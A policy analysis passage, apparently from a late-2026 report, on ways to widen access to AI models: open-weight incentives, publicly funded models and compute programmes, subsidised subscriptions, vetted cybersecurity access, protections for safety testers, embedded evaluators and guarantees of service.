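American labs have little room to publish an open model that beats the best Chinese ones. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that Anthropic had launched only three months before. To beat Kimi outright, an American lab would have to publish something better than a model it had only just begun to earn money from. That model would probably also be good at hacking, which is why the US government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw the weaker Fable 5. A lab could more easily publish a small model that beats Chinese models of the same size, or one trained without hacking material.

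The labs' incentives to join also differ. OpenAI already publishes some weights, so it might get the exemption by doing little more than it does now. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so it would have to give up much more. If it refused to join, it could still benefit from the other labs' work against distillation.

A lab that did join would have reason to publish the weakest model that counted as "capable". Congress could prevent this by tying the standard to the best Chinese open-weight model of similar size on the release date. A lab that would rather not publish would also gain if its model failed the safety tests. A workable law would require a lab whose model failed to submit a safer version within a fixed time or lose the exemption. It would also have to keep talks about security from turning into agreements on prices or release dates.

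With these additions, the trade would most likely produce a steady supply of small and medium-sized open American models. OpenAI and Google already release such models from time to time, but a fixed schedule would let other companies plan products around them. The trade probably wouldn't produce an open model close to the frontier.

### Models trained with public money

Three countries have paid for model training in different ways. In Switzerland, public institutions built a model themselves. The United States gave a grant to a non-profit, and Japan pays part of many companies' computing bills.

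| | Apertus (Switzerland) | Olmo 3 (United States) | Geniac (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Ai2 | Companies and research groups that apply |
| Public support | Staff and time on a public supercomputer | $75 million over five years for Ai2's open-model programme | About 8.4 billion yen for ten projects in the first round |
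| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 32 billion | Varies; Rakuten AI 3.0 has about 700 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | About 6 trillion | Varies |
| What is public | Weights, code and data | Weights, code and data | Varies; some models are closed |

Training the largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the same rule of thumb as before. At the chip speed assumed above, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $6.6 million at $1.50 an hour. The full cost was higher because the project also needed staff, data and test runs, but a rich country can afford it.

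In its developers' own tests, Apertus did about as well on general knowledge as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was more than a year old when Apertus came out. Its strengths are that it covers more than a thousand languages and that its training data excludes text from websites whose owners ask AI developers not to use it. Anyone can use it, and Swiss organisations can run it without depending on an American or Chinese company.

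A shortage of computing doesn't fully explain the gap between Apertus and commercial models. Training Apertus took nearly a third as many operations as the largest Chinese runs. Chinese developers also use more efficient designs and many simulated practice tasks, which a university consortium would have to build or buy. A government that pays only for a supercomputer may still get a mediocre model.

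Olmo 3 has done better for its size. When Ai2 released it in November 2025, it came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in performance after training on about a sixth as much text. The ATOM Project called the reasoning version the best fully open language model so far. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had announced its $75 million grant, to which Nvidia added $77 million, only three months before the release, so Ai2's earlier funding contributed more to Olmo 3 than the grant did.

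The combined $152 million comes to about $30 million a year. Even if Ai2 spent all of it renting chips at $1.50 an hour each, it could run only about 2,300 at a time, less than a quarter of what the ATOM Project recommends. That is enough to study how models learn, but not to build a rival to Kimi K3, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo.

Japan's programme spreads its money more widely. It supported ten projects in its first round, in 2024, and 24 in its third, in 2025. In an early project, Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch, and the company says the model beat GPT-4 on a set of Japanese tests. Other participants adapt existing models, including Chinese ones. Adapting a model costs less than training one from scratch and gives Japanese firms practical experience, but it doesn't guarantee that the public can download what it has helped to pay for.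 Making open weights a condition of the subsidy would guarantee access, though some companies might then not apply.

### Public computing programmes

Researchers who can download a model still need chips to study it. Several governments provide them, but on a much smaller scale than the largest companies.

| Programme | Who pays | Advanced chips | Who may use them | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
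| National AI Research Resource (US) | Federal agencies and donors | 1,360, plus older and donated ones | Researchers and teachers in the US | Free |
| CalCompute (California) | The state, if legislators approve the money | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI factories (EU) | The EU and member states | About 24,000 in the largest machine, Germany's JUPITER | Researchers, start-ups and small firms | Mostly free |
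| IndiaAI Mission | The national government | More than 38,000 of several kinds | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | About 65 rupees (under $1) an hour |
| Meta, for comparison | Meta | 350,000 planned by the end of 2024 | Meta | |

#### The US National AI Research Resource

The American programme, NAIRR, started as a pilot in January 2024 and offers computing time, data and credits for hosted models. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making the programme permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says NSF will spend $35 million over five years on a centre in San Diego to run it. The money is for coordination, training and a website where researchers apply, rather than for chips.

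The count of 1,360 chips comes from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which lists five federally funded systems with H100-class chips. Researchers in other programmes use some of the same machines. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, puts NAIRR's total at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. Even 1,360 chips are useful for most academic work, but one training run of the size behind the largest Chinese models would occupy all of them for 14 months.

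Applicants must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or non-profit. Their projects must involve AI, finish within a year and make the results public. Two or more reviewers read each proposal. A decision can take up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. That is slow in a field where the best open-weight model can change during the wait, although small trial projects get an answer within two weeks.

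Demand is strong, with more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025 (Antypas 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). By September 2026 the pilot had helped about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. Antypas also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project that lets scientists examine and change the inner workings of trillion-parameter models on shared machines. The project is a cheap way to help university groups that can't afford to run Kimi K3.

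NAIRR's weakest point is its reliance on donated computing time, which companies can stop giving when they like. In January 2026 the cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause", according to Dahan and colleagues. The donations can also sound larger than they are. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would give a million hours on H100 chips, equal to running about 114 chips for a year.

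A fairly small amount of regular funding would make a large difference. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House passed a spending bill with $30 million in new money for NAIRR. At $1.50 per chip per hour, that would rent about 2,300 chips for a year, more than all the H100-class chips on the January list. The House Science Committee has voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law and make it harder for a future administration to close.

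#### American states

California's legislature passed a law in 2025 to create CalCompute, but the program can start only once legislators fund it, according to the California Compute coalition. The law calls for a publicly owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and train users. A 14-member group must deliver a plan by 1 January 2027. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the plan must cover costs, possible funding, governance and rules for use.

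Utah has moved faster with a narrower project. KSL's *From supercomputers to startups* reports that the University of Utah has switched on Redtail, a $50 million supercomputer funded by the state, a family foundation, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. Researchers will use it for work such as drug design and air-quality studies, and local businesses should get access later.

NSF hopes to encourage more partnerships like this with a $100 million programme for up to ten state or regional hubs. According to its announcement, the federal money will go towards coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and charities contribute the computing. The programme is meant to reduce uneven access, but states with rich donors or strong universities will find it much easier to secure that computing than poor states will.

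A private donation may soon pay for the use of more advanced chips than NAIRR has in total. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reports that a new company, National Compute, plans to donate $100 million in computing credits to a federal science programme. At $1.50 per chip per hour, the credits would pay for about 7,600 chips for a year. National Compute also wants government agencies to use its network, so the donation would introduce it to possible customers.

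#### Europe and India

The paper "California Compute" puts the budget of the EU's supercomputing programme at €7 billion for 2021–2027. The programme's AI factories combine public supercomputers with technical help, and small requests can get an answer within days. The JUPITER supercomputer alone has nearly 18 times as many advanced chips as NAIRR's federally funded systems, though AI projects share it with climate scientists and other researchers. Europe's weakness is that a start-up can train a model on a public machine but then has to rent chips elsewhere to serve customers, often from an American cloud company.

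Private companies supply most of the chips that India offers, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. The scheme can therefore grow without waiting for a new supercomputer, and the suppliers, rather than the government, are left with the old chips. It can also make large awards. The start-up Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months, three times as many as NAIRR had in its federally funded systems, and published the weights of the resulting models in 2026. But officials may pick the wrong company, and an award of that size could have supported hundreds of university projects instead.

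No public programme has nearly as many AI chips as a leading company. Two years ago, Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s, about 257 times NAIRR's count and nearly 15 times JUPITER's. Public machines can support research, teaching and medium-sized models, but they would have to be far larger to compete at the frontier.

### A publicly run AI service

Most people can't use a supercomputer or a file of model weights, so supporters of a "public option" want a public body to run a chatbot or API alongside the private services, much as a city runs a library. Public AI, a non-profit project, already offers Apertus, Sea-Lion and other publicly funded models free to anyone, on computing that its partners donate. Such a service is therefore technically possible, but Public AI's capacity can drop suddenly if a partner takes back its chips.

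Universities have a more stable form of publicly funded AI. The University of California San Diego developed TritonGPT with its supercomputing centre and has shared parts of it with other campuses, including Berkeley and Merced. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for a similar system based on open-weight models. The colleges have more than 2 million students, according to EIN Presswire's *California, NVIDIA launch first-of-its-kind AI collaboration*, so the request is about $10 per student. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI cost at least $10 per user a month.

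#### What a million users would cost

The cost of a public service depends mainly on how people use it. Suppose a million regular users each send ten requests a day on 300 days a year. An average request has 2,000 tokens of input, including earlier parts of the conversation, and 500 tokens of output. Each user then accounts for 6 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens a year. Fixed costs would be $14 million, made up of 50 staff at $180,000 each and $5 million for security, storage and user support.

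| Model | Tokens, per year | Total, per year | Per user, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at GPT-6 Luna's price | $1.4 million | $15.4 million | $1.28 |
| Ergo | $10.5 million | $24.5 million | $2.04 |
| Ergo, plus one long agent task a week | $83.8 million | $97.8 million | $8.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $108 million | $122 million | $10.17 |

The agent tasks cost $1.41 each, the average Amazon reported for Ergo on its unpublished coding work. One task a week costs seven times as much as all of a user's ordinary conversations. A public service could therefore afford generous limits on chat but would have to ration agents or charge for them.

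The estimate for Ergo is close to the colleges' $21 million request if about half of their students become regular users. The estimate excludes the cost of teaching people to use the service. An adviser to the colleges told CalMatters that university-designed AI is less intuitive than commercial products and needs more careful prompts. If students keep paying for ChatGPT themselves because of this, the low cost per account brings little benefit.

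A public body serving a million users could consider running its own servers. Those users would need about 625 billion tokens a month, more than 100 times the volume at which a single rented server could start to pay for itself. But students in one state mostly sleep at the same time, so demand would fall at night. A university could use the spare capacity then for research jobs that don't need an immediate answer, which is a good reason to plan public computing and a public chatbot together.

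### Objections to public spending

Critics may object that the money will be wasted, because companies already give away better models than governments can train. This objection is strong against funding another general-purpose model, but weaker against funding Apertus's work on languages with few speakers or Olmo's published data, which few companies have a commercial reason to provide. Computing grants can also waste money if the machines stand idle. Publishing how busy the machines are, how long applicants wait and what the projects produce would make such waste easy to spot.

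Political control is a more serious problem, because a government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality, and another president could choose a different standard. Such influence can remain when people download a model's weights. US government testers found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when the testers ran downloaded weights and asked in English.

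A public chatbot would also hold records of what citizens ask. An independent university or non-profit could run it, delete conversations quickly and publish the instructions it gives the model. With open weights, another organisation could run the same model without those instructions, but any bias the developer trained into it would remain. Publicly funding several models is safer than funding one official model, and people should remain free to use private services.

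Public projects also go out of date quickly. Dahan and colleagues still list 472 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which date from 2017, among NAIRR's resources. These are good enough for teaching but far too weak to train a large model. A government that spends two years buying a supercomputer may receive one that is already a generation behind. Renting, as India does, avoids this, but the renter owns nothing when the money runs out. A public service can replace its model whenever a better open one appears. Datasets, tests and trained staff stay useful for longer than chips or models.

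Much of this public money would end up with chipmakers, above all Nvidia. Nvidia helps to fund NAIRR, Ai2 and Redtail, and sells chips to many of the same researchers. If chips are scarce, public orders may also push up prices for everyone else. Governments can reduce the problem by inviting bids from several suppliers and paying for software that runs on different chips. NAIRR already offers some chips from Cerebras, Intel and other makers. But governments can't completely avoid subsidizing chipmakers, because anyone who trains or runs a large model has to buy or rent chips.

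## Ways to widen access to hosted models

Governments can also help people use closed models without asking developers to publish the weights. They can pay for subscriptions, press developers to give access to vetted experts and outside evaluators, or require more reliable service. These policies avoid the main danger of an open-weight release because the developer keeps its filters, usage records and power to withdraw the model, but they also leave users dependent on the developer.

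### Free tiers and subsidised subscriptions

Free tiers already reach far more people than any government programme. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, including paying customers, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Free users need no special hardware or technical skill, but they usually get less use of the best models than subscribers. They also can't join the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic vet individuals for security work, because both require a paid plan. Companies can also cut back their free tiers at any time.

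Some governments buy better access for their citizens. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a deal to offer ChatGPT Plus to everyone in Malta. According to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026), residents aged 14 and over who finish three courses get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal. The courses cover the basics of AI, its everyday uses and its use in learning.

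By early July, 15,839 people had finished the courses and received a subscription. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that by November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. Those 32,000 are nearly 6% of the population of 574,250 given in NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone?*, which is a good result for six months.

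At the usual price of $20 a month, 32,000 subscriptions would cost $7.7 million a year. Malta probably pays less, but outsiders can't check because the government refused to publish its contract with OpenAI, citing commercially sensitive information. It offered only to show the contract to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. The government's figures count courses and subscriptions, so they don't measure how much people use the service or whether it helps them. When the free year ends, recipients will have to pay or lose access unless the government renews the offer, so the scheme also helps OpenAI and Microsoft gain paying customers.

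Malaysia has announced a similar offer for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

Estonia has published more about what happens after people get access. Its school programme, AI Leap, had 20,000 students in its first year and covered 99% of upper secondary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The programme's learning app, ITI, asks students questions to make them think instead of simply answering. AI Leap's head, Visak, reports in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* ("Natural intelligence first, then artificial") that about 12,500 students opened accounts but only 4,000 to 5,700 used the app each month in the spring. They rated it 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asked too many questions.

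Visak says these figures don't yet show that the app improves learning. A University of Tartu study of more than 9,000 students should give the first real answers at the end of 2026. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* ("AI Leap's first school year") reports that some students prefer apps that give them the answer at once. A government can therefore pay for a carefully designed educational product and find that some students use a free chatbot instead.

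The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics also assessed the programme's risks for AI Leap. Its experts warn that an outside supplier could raise its price, have a breakdown or leak data, and that its model could promote values that conflict with Estonia's. But they warn that an app built on Estonia's own infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one on a foreign cloud.

If a government gave each user a voucher to spend with any approved host, it would avoid tying the whole country to one supplier. At the API prices given earlier, a $100 voucher would pay for about 6 of the example jobs on Claude Fable 5.2 or 62 on Ergo. Users could choose between quality and quantity, and hosts of open-weight models could compete for the money. The government would have to approve suppliers and prevent people from reselling their credit, so vouchers would be harder to run than a single contract.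 They would also suit developers and small firms better than people who just want a chatbot.

### Structured access

Some people need abilities that developers don't want to give everyone. In *Structured access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep control of a model and let people use it, normally through a cloud service. The developer would limit what people could do with the model and stop them from getting around the limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Researchers had mostly been debating which models and code to publish, but Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool that people can use without owning a copy.

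*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes levels of access under which less capable systems can be broadly accessible, while the most capable stay behind hosted interfaces or formal agreements. The provider identifies each user and logs what they do, so it can trace every use to someone accountable, and it can revoke their access. The proposal also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

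A scheme that limits access to approved users can give a hospital's security team abilities that criminals don't get, which isn't possible with a model anyone can download. But someone has to decide who deserves access, and in 2026 the developers mostly decided this themselves.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Anthropic first gave a very small group access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first recipients, and reported roughly 40 additional organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated a major attack could affect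 more than 100 million people.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. The partners, who numbered about 200, were at most one in a thousand of that group.

OpenAI gave more people access sooner than Anthropic did. It started its cybersecurity programme, now part of Daybreak, in February, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports a planned expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic opened its newer Mythos models to individual applicants in October, six months after the large companies got the first Mythos model.

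The table shows the levels of access in late 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages of OpenAI.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
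| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | None; the US government helps review each case |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults with a paid plan | Similar defensive work | None published |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and advanced research | None published |

Individuals who join OpenAI's Daybreak need a physical security key, but still get the standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI relaxes these only for organisations with Red access. Daybreak Blue gives individuals fewer refusals on some weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's lowest access level includes Mythos, so an independent researcher can currently get a stronger model for security work from Anthropic than from OpenAI. But the paperwork is easier for established firms. To qualify for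 Red Team access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

Small organisations face another difficulty because they often hire outside firms to protect them. Anthropic requires these firms to get a separate approval for each service they sell. OpenAI doesn't let them use Daybreak for customers' work and directs them to a partner programme instead. A rural clinic may therefore qualify for access but have nobody who can use it while the firm it relies on waits for approval.

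Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires participants, with exceptions for some organisations, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include a promise not to retain data. Data retention would have been a drawback for Hugging Face, whose attack logs were full of credentials.

#### The complaint that large firms get in first

Critics object that a developer can give its largest customers and partners a security advantage. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed circle can make defence narrow and dependent on one company's private decisions about whom to admit. Restricted access is easier to defend for the first few weeks, because engineers at Microsoft or Apple can protect more people with the model than a clinic's staff can. Millions of small users benefit when those companies fix Windows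 or the iPhone.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, and found evidence that early access worked. The American firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the others', and the American firms repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the participating firms' software and more in other firms' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have spread to firms outside the programme.

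The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chinese and Russian firms work under different laws and may disclose flaws differently for other reasons. More disclosures also don't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Mosk still concludes that restricted release creates a security imbalance between countries.

The early partners have also kept their advantage after the emergency. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members move into the highest level without a new review for current models, while other organisations go through a review that involves the US government. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an applicant works in and whether a government could compel the applicant to share its access. Those are real dangers, but a defender in a country that poses them can do little about them.

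*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that developers preserve access for allied countries' cybersecurity agencies, essential services and emergency responders even when they cut off everyone else. This would have helped foreign defenders in June 2026 only if the US government had agreed to exempt them from its order. Developers could address more of the complaint themselves by reserving places for small organisations, publishing how long each type of applicant waits, and letting an independent reviewer hear appeals.

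### Access for researchers

A university researcher who wins free access isn't always allowed to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about use or results. In eight or nine, the public terms showed no clear way for a researcher to use the award for the intended work without the university's approval.

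Such approval can be slow because a university's lawyers have to decide who is liable if something goes wrong. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how long winners take to start using their access. This would be easy to do and stop a company from counting unused credits as help for science.

Researchers who test safeguards also risk having the developer close their account or threaten to sue, because they have to ask a model to help with a crime to find out whether it will. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules on reporting what they find. A technical one would protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by letting them appeal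 to an independent reviewer.

A promise not to sue researchers works best alongside protection for their accounts, because they need both to use the model and to publish their results without risking a lawsuit. A company would still need to act against criminals who pretend to be researchers. It could require researchers to register in advance, test only their own accounts and report serious flaws privately before publishing.

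A safe harbour is cheap and could let far more people study a model than a company would invite, but it covers only what they can learn from outside.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outside evaluators get much closer access. For its June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

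Earlier that year METR had also examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* handles secrecy better, because it tells the public whether the withheld information matters without revealing it. The report states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies had not removed any information that was important to METR's conclusions.

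Two arrangements in the autumn went further. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

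This is better than letting a company approve the whole text. Embedded evaluators can also examine models before release and ask staff how they built them, which someone who only downloads weights can't do. Anthropic compares its visiting evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and answer to a government. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

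*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for trials of more demanding audits that use both vetted people and technical methods, such as proof of how a developer trained a model. Such proof could reduce the need for trust and might help American and Chinese developers check each other. For now, the public has to trust a handful of evaluators. A law could make them more independent by guaranteeing their access, allowing redactions only for listed reasons and limiting how long publication can be delayed.

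### Guarantees of service

Businesses often care more about whether a model will still be available next year than about being able to inspect it. A government could make hosted models more dependable by setting minimum terms for their sale.

**Notice before retirement.** The 60 days' notice that AI Central mentions may be enough for a shop to test a new chatbot, but not for a hospital that has to revalidate a medical tool. In late November 2026, OpenAI warned customers on its help page that it would remove one of its specialised security models from the API on 1 February 2027, about two months later. A law could require longer notice for important uses, except for urgent safety problems.

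**Portable data.** Customers should be able to take their prompts, files and conversation histories with them when they leave a provider. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers rights to switch provider and take their data, and these rights probably cover many hosted AI products. They don't extend to the weights of a fine-tuned closed model, so customers who depend on one would still be partly locked in.

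**Equal terms.** A developer may sell its model to companies that compete with its own products. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. A rule on equal terms would forbid a developer to refuse a customer, or charge it more, simply because it is a rival. The rule would have to allow different treatment for published safety reasons, or it would make trusted access illegal. Officials would then have to check that developers weren't using safety as an excuse.

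**Preservation of old models.** In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't give anyone a right to use it. Running an old model for a few researchers needn't cost much. One eight-chip H200 server, which could hold a compressed model the size of Ergo, costs about $105,000 a year at the spot price used earlier.

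#### Releasing retired weights

Publishing a retired model's weights would let users keep software built on it working, repeat old experiments and study a model that millions of people had used. Elon Musk's xAI set some precedent in August 2025 by publishing the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024.

Releasing a retired model's weights often adds little risk, because by the time a company retires a model after a year or two, people can usually download something better. But the old model may still be unusually dangerous in one subject, so the developer should first test whether an altered copy helps with hacking or biological weapons, and withhold the weights if that help adds to what attackers can already do.

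Companies have other reasons to refuse to publish an old model's weights. The model may share a secret design with its successor, and attackers could use the weights to develop jailbreaks that also work on the new model. It may also have memorised personal information from its training data. A sensible rule could require developers to preserve every widely used model and offer researchers access to it, but to publish the weights only if the model passes checks for these risks. Even then, customers would get the weights of an old model, while their competitors might be paying to use the newest one.

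### Is AI like electricity?

OpenAI says it wants to turn intelligence into a global utility that people can use as much as they need, like electricity. If the comparison held, governments could borrow the rules for utilities, which commonly have to serve everyone in their area, publish their prices and give notice before they disconnect a customer. Malta's contract, which is secret, falls well short of these rules.

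The comparison with utilities fails on price. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station it comes from, but a token from one model may be worth many times as much as a token from another. A cap on the price per million tokens could encourage companies to sell weaker or wordier models. Price controls on utilities also developed around local monopolies, since it makes little sense to run two sets of wires down every street. AI has many sellers, and competition has already cut the price of routine work.

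A duty to serve every adult equally would force a host either to give criminals the abilities it now reserves for vetted defenders or to withhold those abilities from both groups. Unlike an electricity company, which doesn't ask what its customers do with the power, a host has to read requests to stop its model from helping with an attack.

The rules on disconnection transfer better to hosted models. The law could require a host to give a reason before closing an account, allow an appeal and keep essential services running in the meantime, unless there was an immediate danger. These rules would not stop a government from ordering a host to cut off access, so the law would also need to put similar limits on officials.

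### What each measure supplies

The table rates the measures on five benefits that people hope to get from open weights.

| Measure | Lower cost | Privacy | Freedom to modify | Continuity | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier or subsidised subscription | High | None | None | Low | Low |
| Voucher | High | Low | Some, if it covers open-weight models | Some, because users can switch | Low |
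| Trusted access | None | Worse than ordinary access in many cases | Low: fewer refusals, but no access to the weights | Low | Some |
| Legal protection for testers | None | None | None | Some, for their own accounts | High, from outside the model |
| Embedded evaluators | None | None | None | None | High, but by very few people |
| Service guarantees | Some | Low | None | High, except against a government order | Low |
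| Release of retired weights | Some | High | High | High | High |

The ratings in the last row apply only to old models. For current models, no measure in the table provides real privacy from the host or freedom to change the weights, so a hospital that wants both has to use an open-weight model. If the hospital is mainly worried about the bill or about its model being retired suddenly, a subsidy or a good contract could help without any release of weights.

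The measures could be combined at modest cost. Protection for testers and proper notice require little public money, and both help people who already use hosted models. The measures do much less to spread power beyond a few countries and companies, the last benefit of open weights that Tse and colleagues list, because a citizen with a free subscription, a vetted defender and an embedded evaluator all still need someone else's permission.
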